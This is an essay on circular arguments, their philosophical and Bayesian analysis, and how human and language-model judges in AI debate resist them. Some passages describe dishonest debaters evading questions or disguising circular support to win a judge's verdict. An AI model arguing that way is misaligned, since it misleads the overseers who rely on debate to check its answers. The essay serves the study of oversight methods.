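# How well human and language-model judges resist circular arguments

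## Circular arguments and the judges of debates

A circular argument has a premise that is the conclusion itself or that can be supported only by relying on the conclusion. Logicians since Aristotle have discussed such arguments as begging the question (in Latin, *petitio principii*), and logic textbooks still list it as a standard fallacy. Some researchers now hope to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors by having two of them argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker language model. If a debater could win with claims that support only one another, the judge's verdict would be little evidence that the winning answer was correct.

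Suppose two debaters dispute whether a town should reopen an old footbridge. The one in favour argues:

> The bridge is safe because the engineer who inspected it reported that it is, and her report is right. Her report is right because she is a good judge of bridges. She must be a good judge of bridges because she passed this one, and it is safe.

With each arrow standing for "because", the argument has this shape:

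the bridge is safe → the report is right → the engineer is a sound judge → the bridge is safe

Each step is an ordinary reason on its own. An engineer's skill is a reason to trust her report, and a correct verdict is evidence of her skill. Only someone who follows the whole chain of support will notice the problem. The chain is a loop, meaning that it returns to a claim it started from. The debater never supplies grounding, which is support that ends in something both sides already accept, such as the result of a load test.

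An argument can contain a loop and still have grounding. In *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, Walton (2006) draws a diagram in which three sources support one another in a ring, while a fourth source outside the ring independently supports one of them. Walton does not think that this chain begs the question. Likewise, if the engineer had approved forty other bridges and all of them had stood for decades, the evidence for her skill would no longer depend on the safety of this one. The definition includes the word "only" because an argument is not circular if its premise also has independent support. Experiments by the psychologist Lance Rips, which Walton discusses, suggest that people attend to grounding when they judge circularity.

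### Restatement and dependence

An argument can be circular in two ways. In the first, equivalence circularity, the premise restates the conclusion, usually in other words. The standard example, from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, is that unlimited freedom of speech must benefit the state because it is "highly conducive to the interests of the community" that everyone should have perfect liberty to express their sentiments. When Walton enters this argument into Araucaria, a program for drawing argument diagrams, the diagram shows one box supporting another and no sign of a fault, because the program treats two sentences as two propositions. Someone has to recognise that they mean the same thing. How closely they must match is less settled than textbooks suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry, Whately's premise and conclusion are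 the very same proposition, but Walton calls them equivalent "in some sense", and a stubborn defender might insist that the state and the community are different things.

Dependency circularity is harder to see, because the premise differs from the conclusion but can be supported only by relying on that conclusion. The usual example is "God exists because the Bible says so". Colwell (1989), in *God, The Bible and Circularity*, presents it as an exchange between a believer and a sceptic, and extracts an argument with two premises: the Bible is the revealed word of God, and the Bible says that God exists. The first premise implies that God exists but does not restate the conclusion, since God's existence does not imply that any particular book is a revelation. The circularity arises in supporting that premise, because it is difficult to see how anyone could show that a book is God's word without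 first granting that God exists.

Colwell adds that some believers report coming to the Bible with little or no belief in God and experiencing God speaking to them as they read. Such a reader may find the claim about the book more plausible than the claim that God exists, which they draw from the experience only later. If so, the believer has grounds for the premise that do not depend on the conclusion. The sceptic, however, has only the believer's report of the experience. Whether a premise depends on a conclusion can therefore vary with a person's evidence, and the argument's wording alone may not show whether it does.

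Begging the question depends more directly on the audience. It means offering a reason that the listener would accept only if they already accepted the conclusion. In a footnote to *A System of Logic*, Mill quotes the definition from Whately's later editions, which covers all the cases so far: a premise that plainly means the same as the conclusion, a premise that the arguer proves from the conclusion, and a premise that the audience is unlikely to admit except by inferring it from the conclusion. Whately's example is someone who argues that a history is authentic because it records certain facts, when the only evidence for those facts is the history itself.

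An arguer can beg the question without visibly arguing in a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of arguing that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murdering human beings. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but a listener who regards execution as justified killing will not accept the word "murder" until they accept the conclusion. Conversely, a preacher who tells a revival meeting that God's word declares God's existence probably does not beg the question, because nobody there is asking for a proof. Colwell, who takes this example from the logician Howard Kahane, cautions that the charge of circularity applies again if a doubter is present and the preacher means to convince them.

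Explanations can also be circular. If someone asks why melatonin makes people sleepy, the answer that it has sleep-inducing powers only repeats the content of the question. Walton distinguishes this from a circular argument because the listener already believes that melatonin works and wants to understand how. He also describes an economist who says that a recession is caused by people leaving the state, that they leave because of high taxes, that taxes are high because of unemployment, and that unemployment is caused by the recession. This answer may accurately describe a vicious circle in the economy, so a judge who rejected every loop would also reject some true descriptions of feedback.

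### Valid but useless

The simplest circular argument has the form "A, therefore A". It is deductively valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, because the conclusion is itself one of the premises. A judge who checks only whether each step follows from the one before will therefore find nothing wrong with the circular argument for the footbridge.

A circular argument lacks what Walton calls the probative function, the use of premises that a doubter accepts, or can come to accept, to remove doubt about a conclusion. In one of his examples, Kyle doubts that the Bay of Islands is in New Zealand and asks Paris to prove it. Paris replies that the Bay of Islands is in New Zealand, and therefore it is. Kyle doubts the premise as much as the conclusion, so he has no more reason to believe the conclusion than before. Colwell quotes the logician Irving Copi on the general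 point. If people find a proposition acceptable without argument, it needs none, and if they do not, an argument that requires them to accept it as a premise cannot persuade them.

Copi's dilemma is strongest against arguments that merely repeat their conclusion. It assumes that a judge either accepts a claim or does not, but judges usually consider a claim more or less likely. Bayesian accounts measure an argument by how much it should change the probability of its conclusion, and under these accounts some circular arguments have some force.

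### Where the fault lies

Philosophers disagree more about what is wrong with question-begging arguments than about whether they are faulty. Walton traces two accounts of the fault back to Aristotle and finds the modern literature split between them.

On the epistemic account, a circular argument gets the order of knowledge wrong. Aristotle held that a demonstration proceeds from what is better known to what is less well known, so a premise no better known than the conclusion cannot prove it. Walton counts David Sanford and Juho Ritola among the modern philosophers who take the epistemic view. Sanford holds that a primary purpose of argument is to raise reasonable confidence in the conclusion. Ritola holds that an argument is fallacious when the arguer's belief in a premise depends on their reason for believing the conclusion. Kent Wilson surveyed many epistemic principles in 1988 and concluded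 that the project had failed, but Ritola has since defended it.

On the dialectical account, someone who argues in a circle breaches a duty in a dialogue. They have taken on the burden of proving a claim that the other party doubts, but they try to prove it with a premise that the doubter could reach only through that claim. Charles Hamblin revived this approach in *Fallacies* (1970), and Jaakko Hintikka, Jim Mackenzie and Walton developed it. Its basic concept is commitment, meaning what a speaker has gone on record as accepting. Hamblin preferred commitment to belief partly because an analyst can identify it from a transcript without guessing at anyone's state of mind.

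Dialogue rules that prevent circular arguments are hard to write. Walton considers two rules. An answer to "Why A?" may use only premises that the asker already accepts, and nobody may ask "Why A?" while accepting A. Together these block the short circle in which B supports A and A supports B, because B can answer "Why A?" only if the asker accepts B, and then she may not ask "Why B?". But if she accepts A because of B, she can later withdraw her acceptance of B and ask "Why B?". She still accepts A, so the other speaker may offer it as the answer, completing the circle without breaking either rule.

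Walton holds that this exchange contains no fallacy, since her withdrawal cancelled the first argument. He may be right about the speaker, but the listener should also have dropped A if B was her only reason for it. A debater can complete a circle one turn at a time against someone who keeps conclusions after losing the reasons for them.

The revival meeting favours the dialectical account, because the same words can beg the question or not, depending on who is asking. A case by Jonathan Vogel, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* entry, favours the epistemic account. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. She reads "full", concludes from the reading that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After many such agreements, she infers that the gauge is reliable. This procedure seems worthless,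 even though nobody has challenged the gauge and Roxanne has no opponent to answer. On some theories, a belief counts as knowledge whenever a reliable process produced it. Her conclusion would then count as knowledge if the gauge works, which Vogel considers an objection to those theories.

Walton thinks both approaches run into much the same problems and can use the same tools, but the difference matters somewhat for the judge of a debate. Hamblin's dialogues have two parties, and the arguer must convince the one asking the questions. In an AI debate, the debaters must convince a third party, whose commitments may not appear anywhere in the transcript. An outside observer can check whether a debater's claims rest on something the opponent has conceded, but needs information about the judge to check whether they rest on something the judge already knew.

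### Debate and three parts of resistance

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, after which a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train the systems by having them play against each other. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only the line of dispute that the debaters thought decisive, not every consideration about the two places. The method relies on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie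 than to refute a lie", though the authors say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

A circular argument is an easy case for that claim only if the judge gives weight to the refutation, which is short: the third reason repeats the first claim. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the theory of the method, points out that the original analysis assumes a judge who can identify the problems in an argument given enough information. The essay's own argument also assumes that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad. Circular arguments easily meet this second assumption. It is much less certain that judges meet the first, and Walton remarks that the length of a chain of reasoning can be enough to conceal its circularity.

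Early trials with human debaters gave some reason for concern, though they examined judging in general rather than circular arguments specifically. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates that OpenAI ran in 2019 on tricky physics problems. In the free-form versions, the dishonest debater could often ignore a question or pretend to misunderstand it, and judges struggled to keep track of which objections had been answered. Debaters often seemed to repeat slightly different versions of their most compelling point instead of narrowing down the disagreement. Such repetition is not necessarily circular, but a judge who loses track of unanswered objections would find it hard to notice when a debater's reasoning returns to an earlier claim.

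Resistance to a circular argument has three parts: noticing that a premise restates the conclusion or depends on it, discounting the argument so that it gets no more weight than it deserves, and deciding on the verdict that the rest of the evidence supports. A judge can succeed at one and fail at another. One judge of the footbridge debate might point out the loop when asked but still become more confident that the bridge is safe after hearing the argument three times from a fluent speaker. Another might feel that the case is thin and mark it down without being able to name the fault. A third might miss the loop but vote correctly because the opponent produced a photograph of a cracked beam.

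Experiments measure different parts of resistance to circular arguments. Asking people whether a passage is circular measures whether they notice the circularity. Asking how convincing they find it, compared with a version that has independent support, measures whether they discount it. Most debate experiments measure the judge's final decision. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for instance, the instructions assign each debater one of two opposing statements for three rounds, forbid it to concede, and make winning its primary objective. A judge then picks the winner. A debater defending the false statement must therefore keep arguing even after it runs out of evidence, and circular support is one of the few things it can still offer. The instructions in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) allow a finer comparison.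 They fix the evidence and conclusion of a debating turn, while a separate style plan sets how the turn connects them, so a change in verdict would suggest that the presentation caused it.

Neither design tests circularity specifically. A judge who recognized that the footbridge argument was circular could give the same verdict as one who just happened to notice the photograph. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to run the same debate with and without the circularity, or ask the judge how strong the argument was.

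## When a circular argument should change a judge's mind

An experimenter who asks a judge how strong an argument is needs to know the right answer. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford propose measuring an argument's strength by how far it should shift the probability of its conclusion. This standard does not depend on anyone's reactions, which matters because, as Hahn (2020) points out in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, an argument that convinces people is not necessarily one that should. Hahn and Oaksford first applied the standard to the argument from ignorance ("ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't"). Hahn, Oaksford and Corner (2005), in *Circular arguments, begging the question and the formalization of argument strength*, then extended it to circular reasoning.

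### One report, one update

The standard rests on Bayes' rule, which combines three numbers. The prior is the judge's degree of belief in the claim before hearing the evidence. The other two are the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. Writing C for the claim and e for the evidence, the rule is:

P(C given e) = P(e if C) × P(C) ÷ [P(e if C) × P(C) + P(e if not C) × P(not C)]

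In the footbridge example, a judge gives a 0.2 probability that the bridge is safe, then learns that an engineer inspected it and reported that it is safe. If engineers like her approve 90% of safe bridges and 30% of unsafe ones, the new probability is 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.43.

The judge still thinks the bridge is more likely unsafe than safe, but the report was decent evidence. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) distinguish a listener's final conviction from the change an argument produces in it, which they call the argument's force. One measure of force is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3, so the odds that the bridge is safe rise from 1:4 to 3:4.

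So far nobody has argued in a circle. Now the debater adds that the report must be right because the engineer is a good judge of bridges, as her approval of this safe bridge proves. A judge who takes this as fresh support, and applies the same numbers again at each turn of the loop, will go wrong quickly:

| What the judge has counted | Odds that the bridge is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
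| The report, once | 3 to 4 | 0.43 |
| The report, twice | 9 to 4 | 0.69 |
| The report, three times | 27 to 4 | 0.87 |

The arithmetic in each row is correct, but the judge should not use the ratio of 3 twice. Once the judge knows what the report says, a second hearing will repeat it whether or not the bridge is safe, so that hearing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability should stay at 0.43. A probability of 0.69 would be justified if a second engineer with the same record had inspected the bridge independently and reached the same conclusion. Double counting therefore gives the judge a belief that only stronger evidence would justify. Psychologists have tested how readily people make this mistake.

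### Why a bare restatement should move nobody

Hahn and Oaksford give "God exists, because God exists" as an example of a bare restatement. *Rational argument, rational inference*, a review of Bayesian work on argument, explains that it can be valid and still useless because logic concerns how statements fit together at a single time, while people usually argue to change a belief. Other valid arguments can change beliefs, so validity does not make an argument useless.

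A premise that restates the conclusion should leave the judge's probability unchanged. If the judge gives the conclusion "the bridge is safe" a probability of 0.2, the premise "the bridge is safe" also has a probability of 0.2, because it is the same claim. If the premise is true, the bridge is certainly safe, and if it is false, the bridge is certainly not, so the judge's overall probability is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. The judge would get a probability of 1 by entering the premise into Bayes' rule as something they had learned, since the premise is certain to be true if the conclusion is true and certain to be false if it is not. That would be a mistake, because the judge has not learned that the premise is true.

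The judge has learned only that a debater said the sentence. A debater told to defend the bridge would say it whether or not the bridge was safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge's belief should not change. If a retired bridge inspector with no side to defend said "it's safe because it's safe", that would be some evidence, because she is less likely to say it of a dangerous bridge. The weight would come from her expertise, though, and saying it twice would add nothing.

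### The Bible and the cloud chamber

The Bayesian standard departs most from the textbooks on arguments with dependency circularity. In *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) compare the familiar argument that God exists because the Bible, God's word, says so with an argument from physics. The physics argument is that electrons exist because we can see 3 cm tracks in a cloud chamber (a device in which charged particles leave visible trails), and such tracks are signatures of electrons. The two arguments have the same structure, since the tracks cannot be signatures of electrons unless electrons exist, just as the Bible cannot be the word of God unless God exists. Yet scientists reason this way whenever they infer something they cannot observe directly. Hahn and Oaksford conclude that the fault in the textbook examples lies in their content, not their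 form.

The analysis has three levels. The first is an observation: there are tracks in the chamber, or a book says that God exists. The second interprets the observation as the signature of an electron or as the word of God. The third is the hypothesis that electrons, or God, exist. The interpretation is uncertain and depends on the hypothesis. The observation does not depend on the hypothesis, so it can still raise the probability of both the interpretation and the hypothesis.

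Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each hypothesis a prior of 0.2. If the hypothesis is true, they think there is a 0.8 chance that the interpretation is also true, in which case the observation is certain. For the tracks, they put the chance that something else would produce the same observation at 0.02. The probability of seeing tracks is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.804 if electrons exist and 0.02 if they do not, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 40. Their belief in electrons should rise from 0.2 to 0.91.

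For the book, they put the chance that people would have written it anyway at 0.8. The two probabilities are then 0.96 and 0.8, their ratio is 1.2, and belief in God should rise from 0.2 to 0.23. The argument's form and the prior are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the alternative explanations. Hahn and Oaksford likewise expect the Bible's existence to strengthen most people's belief only slightly, because it has many other plausible explanations, but they add that people's priors matter too.

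The electron example also counts against two older standards. In classical logic a premise is either accepted or not, so an argument that needs its conclusion as a premise can never change a belief, and the electron argument is as bad as the Bible argument. Under Theophrastus' rule, which Walton favours for everyday reasoning, the conclusion of a chain of deductive steps can be no stronger than the weakest link. An interpretation that implies the hypothesis can never be more probable than the hypothesis. In the electron example, the interpretation's probability starts at 0.16, against 0.2 for the hypothesis, and ends just below 0.91. Hahn and Oaksford argue that if the conclusion could be no stronger than this link, belief in electrons should never rise, whatever appeared in the chamber.

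By the strict definition, the electron argument is not circular for physicists, because their knowledge of what leaves trails in a cloud chamber supports the premise independently of the conclusion. Hahn and Oaksford call this kind of reasoning "self-dependent justification". The figure of 0.02 represents the physicists' knowledge, so someone who has heard only the sentence about 3 cm tracks has no basis for using it. If their only reason for ruling out other causes is that such tracks are signatures of electrons, their argument is circular.

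On the Bayesian account, therefore, an argument has force only if it has independent support. Both arguments have some grounding, since believers and sceptics agree that the book exists and says what it says. But that fact supports the hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and the judge needs a reason independent of the hypothesis to think so.

### Other ways to draw the line

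Some accounts distinguish harmless circles from harmful ones without using probabilities. *Going Around in Circles* (2024) presents a formal system that counts a circle as vicious when an inference step supports itself, directly or indirectly, and as benign when a premise is the same proposition as the conclusion. A bare restatement is therefore benign. That classification may be useful in logic, but it does not help a judge decide whether to believe the restated claim. *Pathological Circularity* gives a test that is more useful to a judge. It starts from the idea that all good arguments are weakly circular, and treats a circular argument as faulty when it relies on an assumption that the audience cannot accept without further argument.

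*In Defense of the Objective Epistemic Approach to Argumentation* (Biro and Siegel, 2006) asks whether anyone could know or reasonably believe an argument's premises without relying on its conclusion. In a case it discusses from David Sanford, someone argues that all members of a club attended the University of Texas, that Twardowski is a member, and that he therefore attended it. The arguer believes the first premise only because he has asked every member, including Twardowski. He doesn't know that a bylaw restricts membership to people who attended the university. Sanford says that the arguer begs the question. Biro and Siegel answer that perhaps the arguer does, but the argument does not, because someone could believe the first premise on the basis of the bylaw instead.

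Biro and Siegel's distinction between arguer and argument is useful, but their test is a poor way to score a debate judge. If neither debater mentions the bylaw, the judge can't take it into account. A judge who then gives the argument little weight is responding correctly to the transcript, even though the argument passes their test. The Bayesian standard instead scores judges on the evidence they have.

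### The objection from dialogue

Walton (1994), in *Begging the question as a pragmatic fallacy*, argues that one can properly evaluate begging the question only in the context of a dialogue. This view leads to the more basic objection that a likelihood ratio of 1 shows that the speaker added nothing, but not that the speaker owed the other party a reason and failed to give one.

Hahn uses the argument about ghosts to answer dialogue theories in general. Some of these theories hold that the argument is weak because the speaker illegitimately tries to shift the burden of proof. But it seems just as weak to someone who reads it outside any dialogue, and the same form of argument seems acceptable when it concerns a drug that has passed clinical trials. Hahn thinks this explanation reverses cause and effect. A speaker who offers a poor argument may be shifting the burden illegitimately, but only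 because the argument is already poor. Likewise, "God exists, because God exists" is no better on a page than in a conversation.

This reply works less well when the same argument begs the question for one audience but not for another. In such cases, the Bayesian account relies on differences in prior belief. In an example that Hahn and Oaksford borrow from Polycarp Ikuenobe, an argument against abortion that assumes a fetus is a living human being may be adequate for listeners who already believe this and weak for others.

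Some of Walton's point still holds. Hazlett (2006), in *Epistemic conceptions of begging the question*, agrees with several epistemologists that a person may reason permissibly to a conclusion and still be unable to present the reasoning without begging the question. Colwell's believer, who experienced God speaking while reading the Bible, may be in that position before a sceptic. What the believer should think is then a separate question from what the believer can fairly offer as proof. *Rational argument, rational inference* accepts a similar division between rules about evidence and rules of procedure. Both are needed, because an argument can go wrong when the evidence is weak or when one party refuses to let the other speak.

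In a debate, though, a breach of duty can itself be evidence about the claim. Hahn and Oaksford hold that the absence of toxic effects supports a drug's safety to the extent that the tests would have revealed them. The same reasoning applies when an opponent asks for a load test and the debater answers with a circular argument. If debaters defending true claims did this in one debate out of ten, and those defending false claims in four out of ten, the likelihood ratio would be a quarter, and a judge whose confidence in the claim was 0.43 should lower it to about 0.16. These frequencies are guesses, and if both kinds of debater argue in circles equally often, the judge's confidence should not change. But a judge who loses confidence in a claim after hearing a circular defence of it has not necessarily overreacted.

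### Priors and precision

Hahn and Oaksford argue that the standard still constrains verdicts even though argument strength depends on what a judge already believes. As long as nobody starts at exactly 0 or 1, enough suitable evidence will bring people together whatever their priors. Where evidence is scarce, the account leaves room for legitimate disagreement, which they consider a virtue. People with different priors should still agree about the relative strength of arguments, unless they also disagree about the evidence. The engineer's report, for example, should triple a judge's odds, raising a belief of 0.2 to 0.43 and a belief of 0.5 to 0.75. An experimenter can therefore ask for a judge's belief before and after an argument and score the change.

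This works better for the bridge example than for the Bible example. Believers and sceptics have different priors, but they also disagree about how likely such a book would be if there were no God. They therefore disagree about the likelihood ratio, and no single ratio is correct for everyone. An experimenter who wants a clear standard will need to use arguments whose evidence has known error rates, or compare two versions of an argument that differ only in whether the support is independent.

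Walton and Robert Ennis raise a related worry, that people can rarely put exact numbers on their premises. Hahn and Oaksford answer that a judge can use a coarse scale of perhaps five points, from "very unlikely" to "almost certain", and check whether the conclusion changes when the numbers do. If the judge knows only that engineers approve between 20% and 45% of unsafe bridges, instead of exactly 30%, one proper update takes the judge from 0.2 to somewhere between 0.33 and 0.53, a wide range that is still far below 0.87.

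Using probability theory as the standard also needs a defence. Corner and Hahn (2013), in *Normative theories of argumentation*, examine what makes any rule a norm for argument and conclude that the Bayesian approach has a solid basis. One reason, which Hahn sets out, is accuracy. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the square of the gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. Formal results show that someone who wants to keep this error low should hold coherent probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, took up the empirical question of whether people's ratings of circular arguments follow the Bayesian pattern.

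### The cost of rejecting every circle

Brown (1994), in *Circular Justifications*, observes that philosophers commonly reject a justification out of hand if the argument for it is circular. *Circularity*, a chapter on inductive support in science, argues that some circularities are benign and that identifying one is only a first step. Hahn (2011), in the review *The problem of circularity in evidence, argument, and explanation*, applies this caution to psychology, where several articles had found seemingly circular arguments and explanations throughout the research. Hahn asks whether circularity was really the underlying problem.

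One criticized practice was to pick out the most responsive spots in a set of brain scans and then measure their response using the same scans. Under Bayes' rule, the specific problem is that the result is quite likely even if the claim is false, because picking the highest readings can produce an apparent response from random noise. Calling the practice circular would not by itself identify the remedy, which is to measure the chosen spots in new scans.

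A judge who rejects a circular argument outright can lose useful testimony. *Begging the Question in Arguments Based on Testimony* (Walton, 2005) describes a case in which *a*, *b* and *c* vouch for the credentials of *d*, while *b*, *d* and *e* vouch for those of *a*. The argument is circular because *a* and *d* vouch for each other. But *b*, *c* and *e* are not part of that circle, and their testimony counts as evidence if they know the people they vouch for. A good judge ignores the support that *a* and *d* gain merely from endorsing each other and considers the rest.

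Both mistakes increase a judge's expected error, as measured by the Brier score. If the right probability for the footbridge is 0.43, dismissing the whole argument and staying at 0.2 adds about 0.05. Counting the report twice adds about 0.07, and counting it three times adds about 0.20. If the judge only has to pick a side, dismissing the argument does no harm in this example, because 0.2 and 0.43 both favour the opponent. With a prior of 0.3, however, the engineer's report should raise the probability to 0.56, and a judge who discarded the report because it was part of a circular argument would vote for the wrong side.

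## How adults rate circular arguments

The Bayesian standard sets how much weight a circular argument deserves, but people may give it more or less. Psychologists have seldom measured directly how much weight people give. The closest experiments are by Rips, who asked people to judge whether an argument was circular and whether it was reasonable. People relied on different features for each judgement.

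### Circular or reasonable

In the earlier *Reasoning Dialogues*, Rips, Brem and Bailenson (1999) studied how people follow arguments in conversation. They describe such a conversation as an arrangement of moves in which speakers make claims, ask for justification, and attack claims or the justifications for them. They report that people's view of how much a speaker still has to prove depends on this arrangement as well as on the content of the claims.

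Rips (2002), in *Circular reasoning*, suggests that circularity may depend on three separate features. Suppose a councillor gives the footbridge argument to a resident who keeps asking why, and the councillor ends up repeating that the bridge is safe. The first feature is this repetition. The second is where the repeated claim appears. Here it returns in the same line of justification, as a reason for something that was meant to support it. If the resident had instead changed the subject and asked why the insurance would be cheap, the councillor could have answered "because the bridge is safe" without arguing in a circle. The third feature is grounding, which is whether the two already agree on something that supports the repeated claim, as they would if the resident had watched a load test last spring.

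Rips tested whether each feature affects people's judgements:

| Feature | Effect on "Is it circular?" | Effect on "Is it reasonable?" |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier claim returns | Large | Present |
| It returns in the same line of justification | Large | Small |
| Agreed information supports it | Very small | Present |

These results on circular arguments show that people attend to grounding mainly when they judge whether an argument is reasonable, and hardly at all when they judge whether it is circular. People seem to use the word "circular" to describe the shape of an argument, and would probably apply it even to Walton's ring of sources, which has support from outside.

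Neither judgement matches the standard from probability theory. Someone who rejected every argument they called circular would reject well-supported conclusions along with unsupported ones. Someone who relied on their sense of what is reasonable would be better at telling these apart, but would largely miss the difference between using a claim to support itself and using it to support something else, which greatly affects how much the argument should change a belief.

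Brem's three-page commentary, *Structure and pragmatics in informal argument* (2003), presents Rips's study as further evidence about the roles of structure and pragmatics in everyday argument. Pragmatics is the study of how context affects what people do with words. In these terms, the place where a claim returns is part of structure, and what the two parties already agree on is part of pragmatics. This distinction helps in reading the table, but the commentary adds little independent support because Brem was one of Rips's co-authors on the earlier work about dialogues.

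### A judge asked only who argued better

In debate experiments, judges usually decide who won or which answer is right, and are rarely asked whether an argument is circular. A question about who argued better is closer to Rips's question about reasonableness, so the right-hand column of the table is probably the better guide to what a judge answering it will notice.

If so, the judge has some protection, because people rate arguments lower for repetition and for lack of grounding. A circular argument usually repeats an earlier claim, and it has no grounding if nothing outside the loop supports it. The councillor's argument should therefore look poor even to a resident who could not explain what was wrong with it.

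Honest debaters repeat themselves too. Suppose one debater proves with a load test that a bridge is safe, then relies on its safety in separate arguments about insurance, the route to school and the cost of a replacement. Her opponent argues that the bridge is dangerous because a surveyor said so, and that the surveyor is reliable because he was right about this bridge. Her three repetitions are legitimate, but his single repetition makes his argument circular. A judge who reacts to repetition and pays little attention to where the repeated claim appears in the argument could still find her more tiresome. The load test should count in her favor, but only if the judge still remembers it when the debater gets to the cost of a replacement.

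A debater may also be able to make a circular argument look grounded. Both sides accept that the surveyor wrote a report, so if the debater keeps mentioning it, the case will seem to rest on agreed facts, even though the report is only as reliable as the surveyor. Rewording the repeated claim would also help, because a judge has to recognise a repetition before objecting to it. These are conjectures about debates, based on ratings that people gave outside a debate.

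An experimenter could ask the judge both of Rips's questions. An argument that the judge calls circular but reasonable may well have support from outside the loop, while one it calls circular and unreasonable probably doesn't. The experimenter should worry if the judge calls an argument reasonable and not circular when it is known to contain only a loop.

### Does content change the ratings?

Rips's features concern the structure of an argument and the common ground between the parties. Hahn and Oaksford asked whether people also respond to content as probability theory requires. In their 2007 experiments, participants judged the strength of three traditional fallacies: the argument from ignorance, the circular argument and the slippery slope, which objects to a first step because of where it might lead.

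If people follow the Bayesian pattern, they should rate circular arguments of the same form differently depending on their content, as with the Bible and the cloud chamber. If they instead reject circular arguments because of their form, as the textbooks recommend, content should not affect their ratings.

Hahn and Oaksford conclude that Bayesian accounts of reasoning can be extended to argumentation. They base this on all three kinds of argument, so it is less specific to circular arguments than Rips's findings are. Their conclusion is also mainly about which factors affect people's ratings. Ranking arguments correctly is easier than judging how much they differ in strength, and a debate judge needs to do both.

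The footbridge example shows why. Counting the engineer's report twice raised the judge's probability that the bridge was safe to 0.69 instead of 0.43. If the engineer were laxer and approved 60% of unsafe bridges instead of 30%, the same mistake would raise it to 0.36 instead of 0.27. A judge who double counts still finds the stricter engineer more convincing, as the theory requires, but overestimates the evidence in both cases. With the stricter engineer, the mistake also changes the judge's conclusion from probably unsafe to probably safe.

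The wording of the question also matters. Researchers in this tradition usually show people a short dialogue and ask how convinced a listener in it should now be. Less often, they ask how convinced the participants themselves are, which is closer to a debate judge's situation because the judge also responds to the argument directly. The answers can differ, since someone might think a listener shouldn't be convinced by a circular argument and still be convinced by it themselves.

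In *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Hahn, Corner (2008) uses circular arguments to argue that an argument's strength depends on its content. Corner objects that accounts based on rules of discussion have difficulty explaining why two arguments differ in strength when only the subject changes. In one example, someone dates a fossil to the Neolithic because it lay in a rock layer that had already yielded many fossils believed to be Neolithic. Geologists use rock layers to date fossils and fossils to date rock layers, and Corner finds this mutual support intuitively acceptable. It may be acceptable if some of the earlier fossils were dated in another way, but if all of them were dated from the layer, the new find adds no evidence about the layer's age.

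Corner offers the fossil example as an intuition and does not report ratings of it. The thesis's experiments tested slippery slope arguments and arguments about scientific and non-scientific topics. People evaluated the scientific and non-scientific arguments broadly as Bayesian theory predicts. This is encouraging about how people rate arguments in general, but it does not show how they rate circular ones.

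### Recognising textbook fallacies

A larger body of research tests whether people can recognise many kinds of fallacy. In *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy*, Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (2022) asked 58 Finnish volunteers to read 120 short arguments on a screen and move the cursor to a button marked "Strong" or "Weak". The instructions gave two example arguments for keeping Swedish compulsory in Finnish schools. The strong example was that language skills improve young people's job prospects, and the weak one was that Swedish is also compulsory in Sweden.

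The experiment compared two accounts of how people recognise a fallacy. According to the corrective account, people find a bad argument convincing at first and reject it only after slower thinking. According to the other, people have learned to recognise weak arguments so well that they see the right answer immediately. Halfway through, the experimenters told 30 of the volunteers to trust their first impressions and the other 28 to answer as carefully as they could. They also recorded the cursor's path, because people who are undecided between two answers tend to move the cursor towards one before clicking on the other.

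Participants who trusted their first impressions became about a third faster. Their error rate rose by three percentage points while the careful group's stayed the same, but this difference could be due to chance. Wrong answers took about 50% longer than correct ones. The cursor also strayed further towards the correct button before a wrong answer than towards the wrong button before a correct answer. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri think this suggests that people who accept a fallacy are at least dimly aware that something is wrong with it. But some of the arguments may simply have been harder, which would cause both hesitation and mistakes.

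This is fairly good news about fallacies in general, but error rates were so low throughout that careful thinking had little room to improve them, and the university setting may have made everyone careful from the start. Other evidence about quick judgements is less reassuring. When Hornikx and colleagues (2021) had people rate causal arguments with and without time pressure, the two sets of ratings were unrelated.

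The result is almost no evidence about circular arguments, though, because they were one of 14 types of fallacy in the materials and Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri analysed all the types together. Three experts had first removed the ambiguous items, which left 53 fallacies and 29 reasonable arguments. None of the 53 fallacies is a plain restatement, but two look circular under the definition used here. One is that violence on television causes youth violence, and that the existence of youth violence proves television is to blame. Youth violence has many possible causes, so it is evidence against television only for someone who already accepts the first claim. The other is that states are built on laws, and that laws are true because governments have decided on them. Rating both of these as strong instead of weak would raise a volunteer's error rate on the fallacies by less than four percentage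 points, so people could misjudge every circular argument in the test and still do very well on it.

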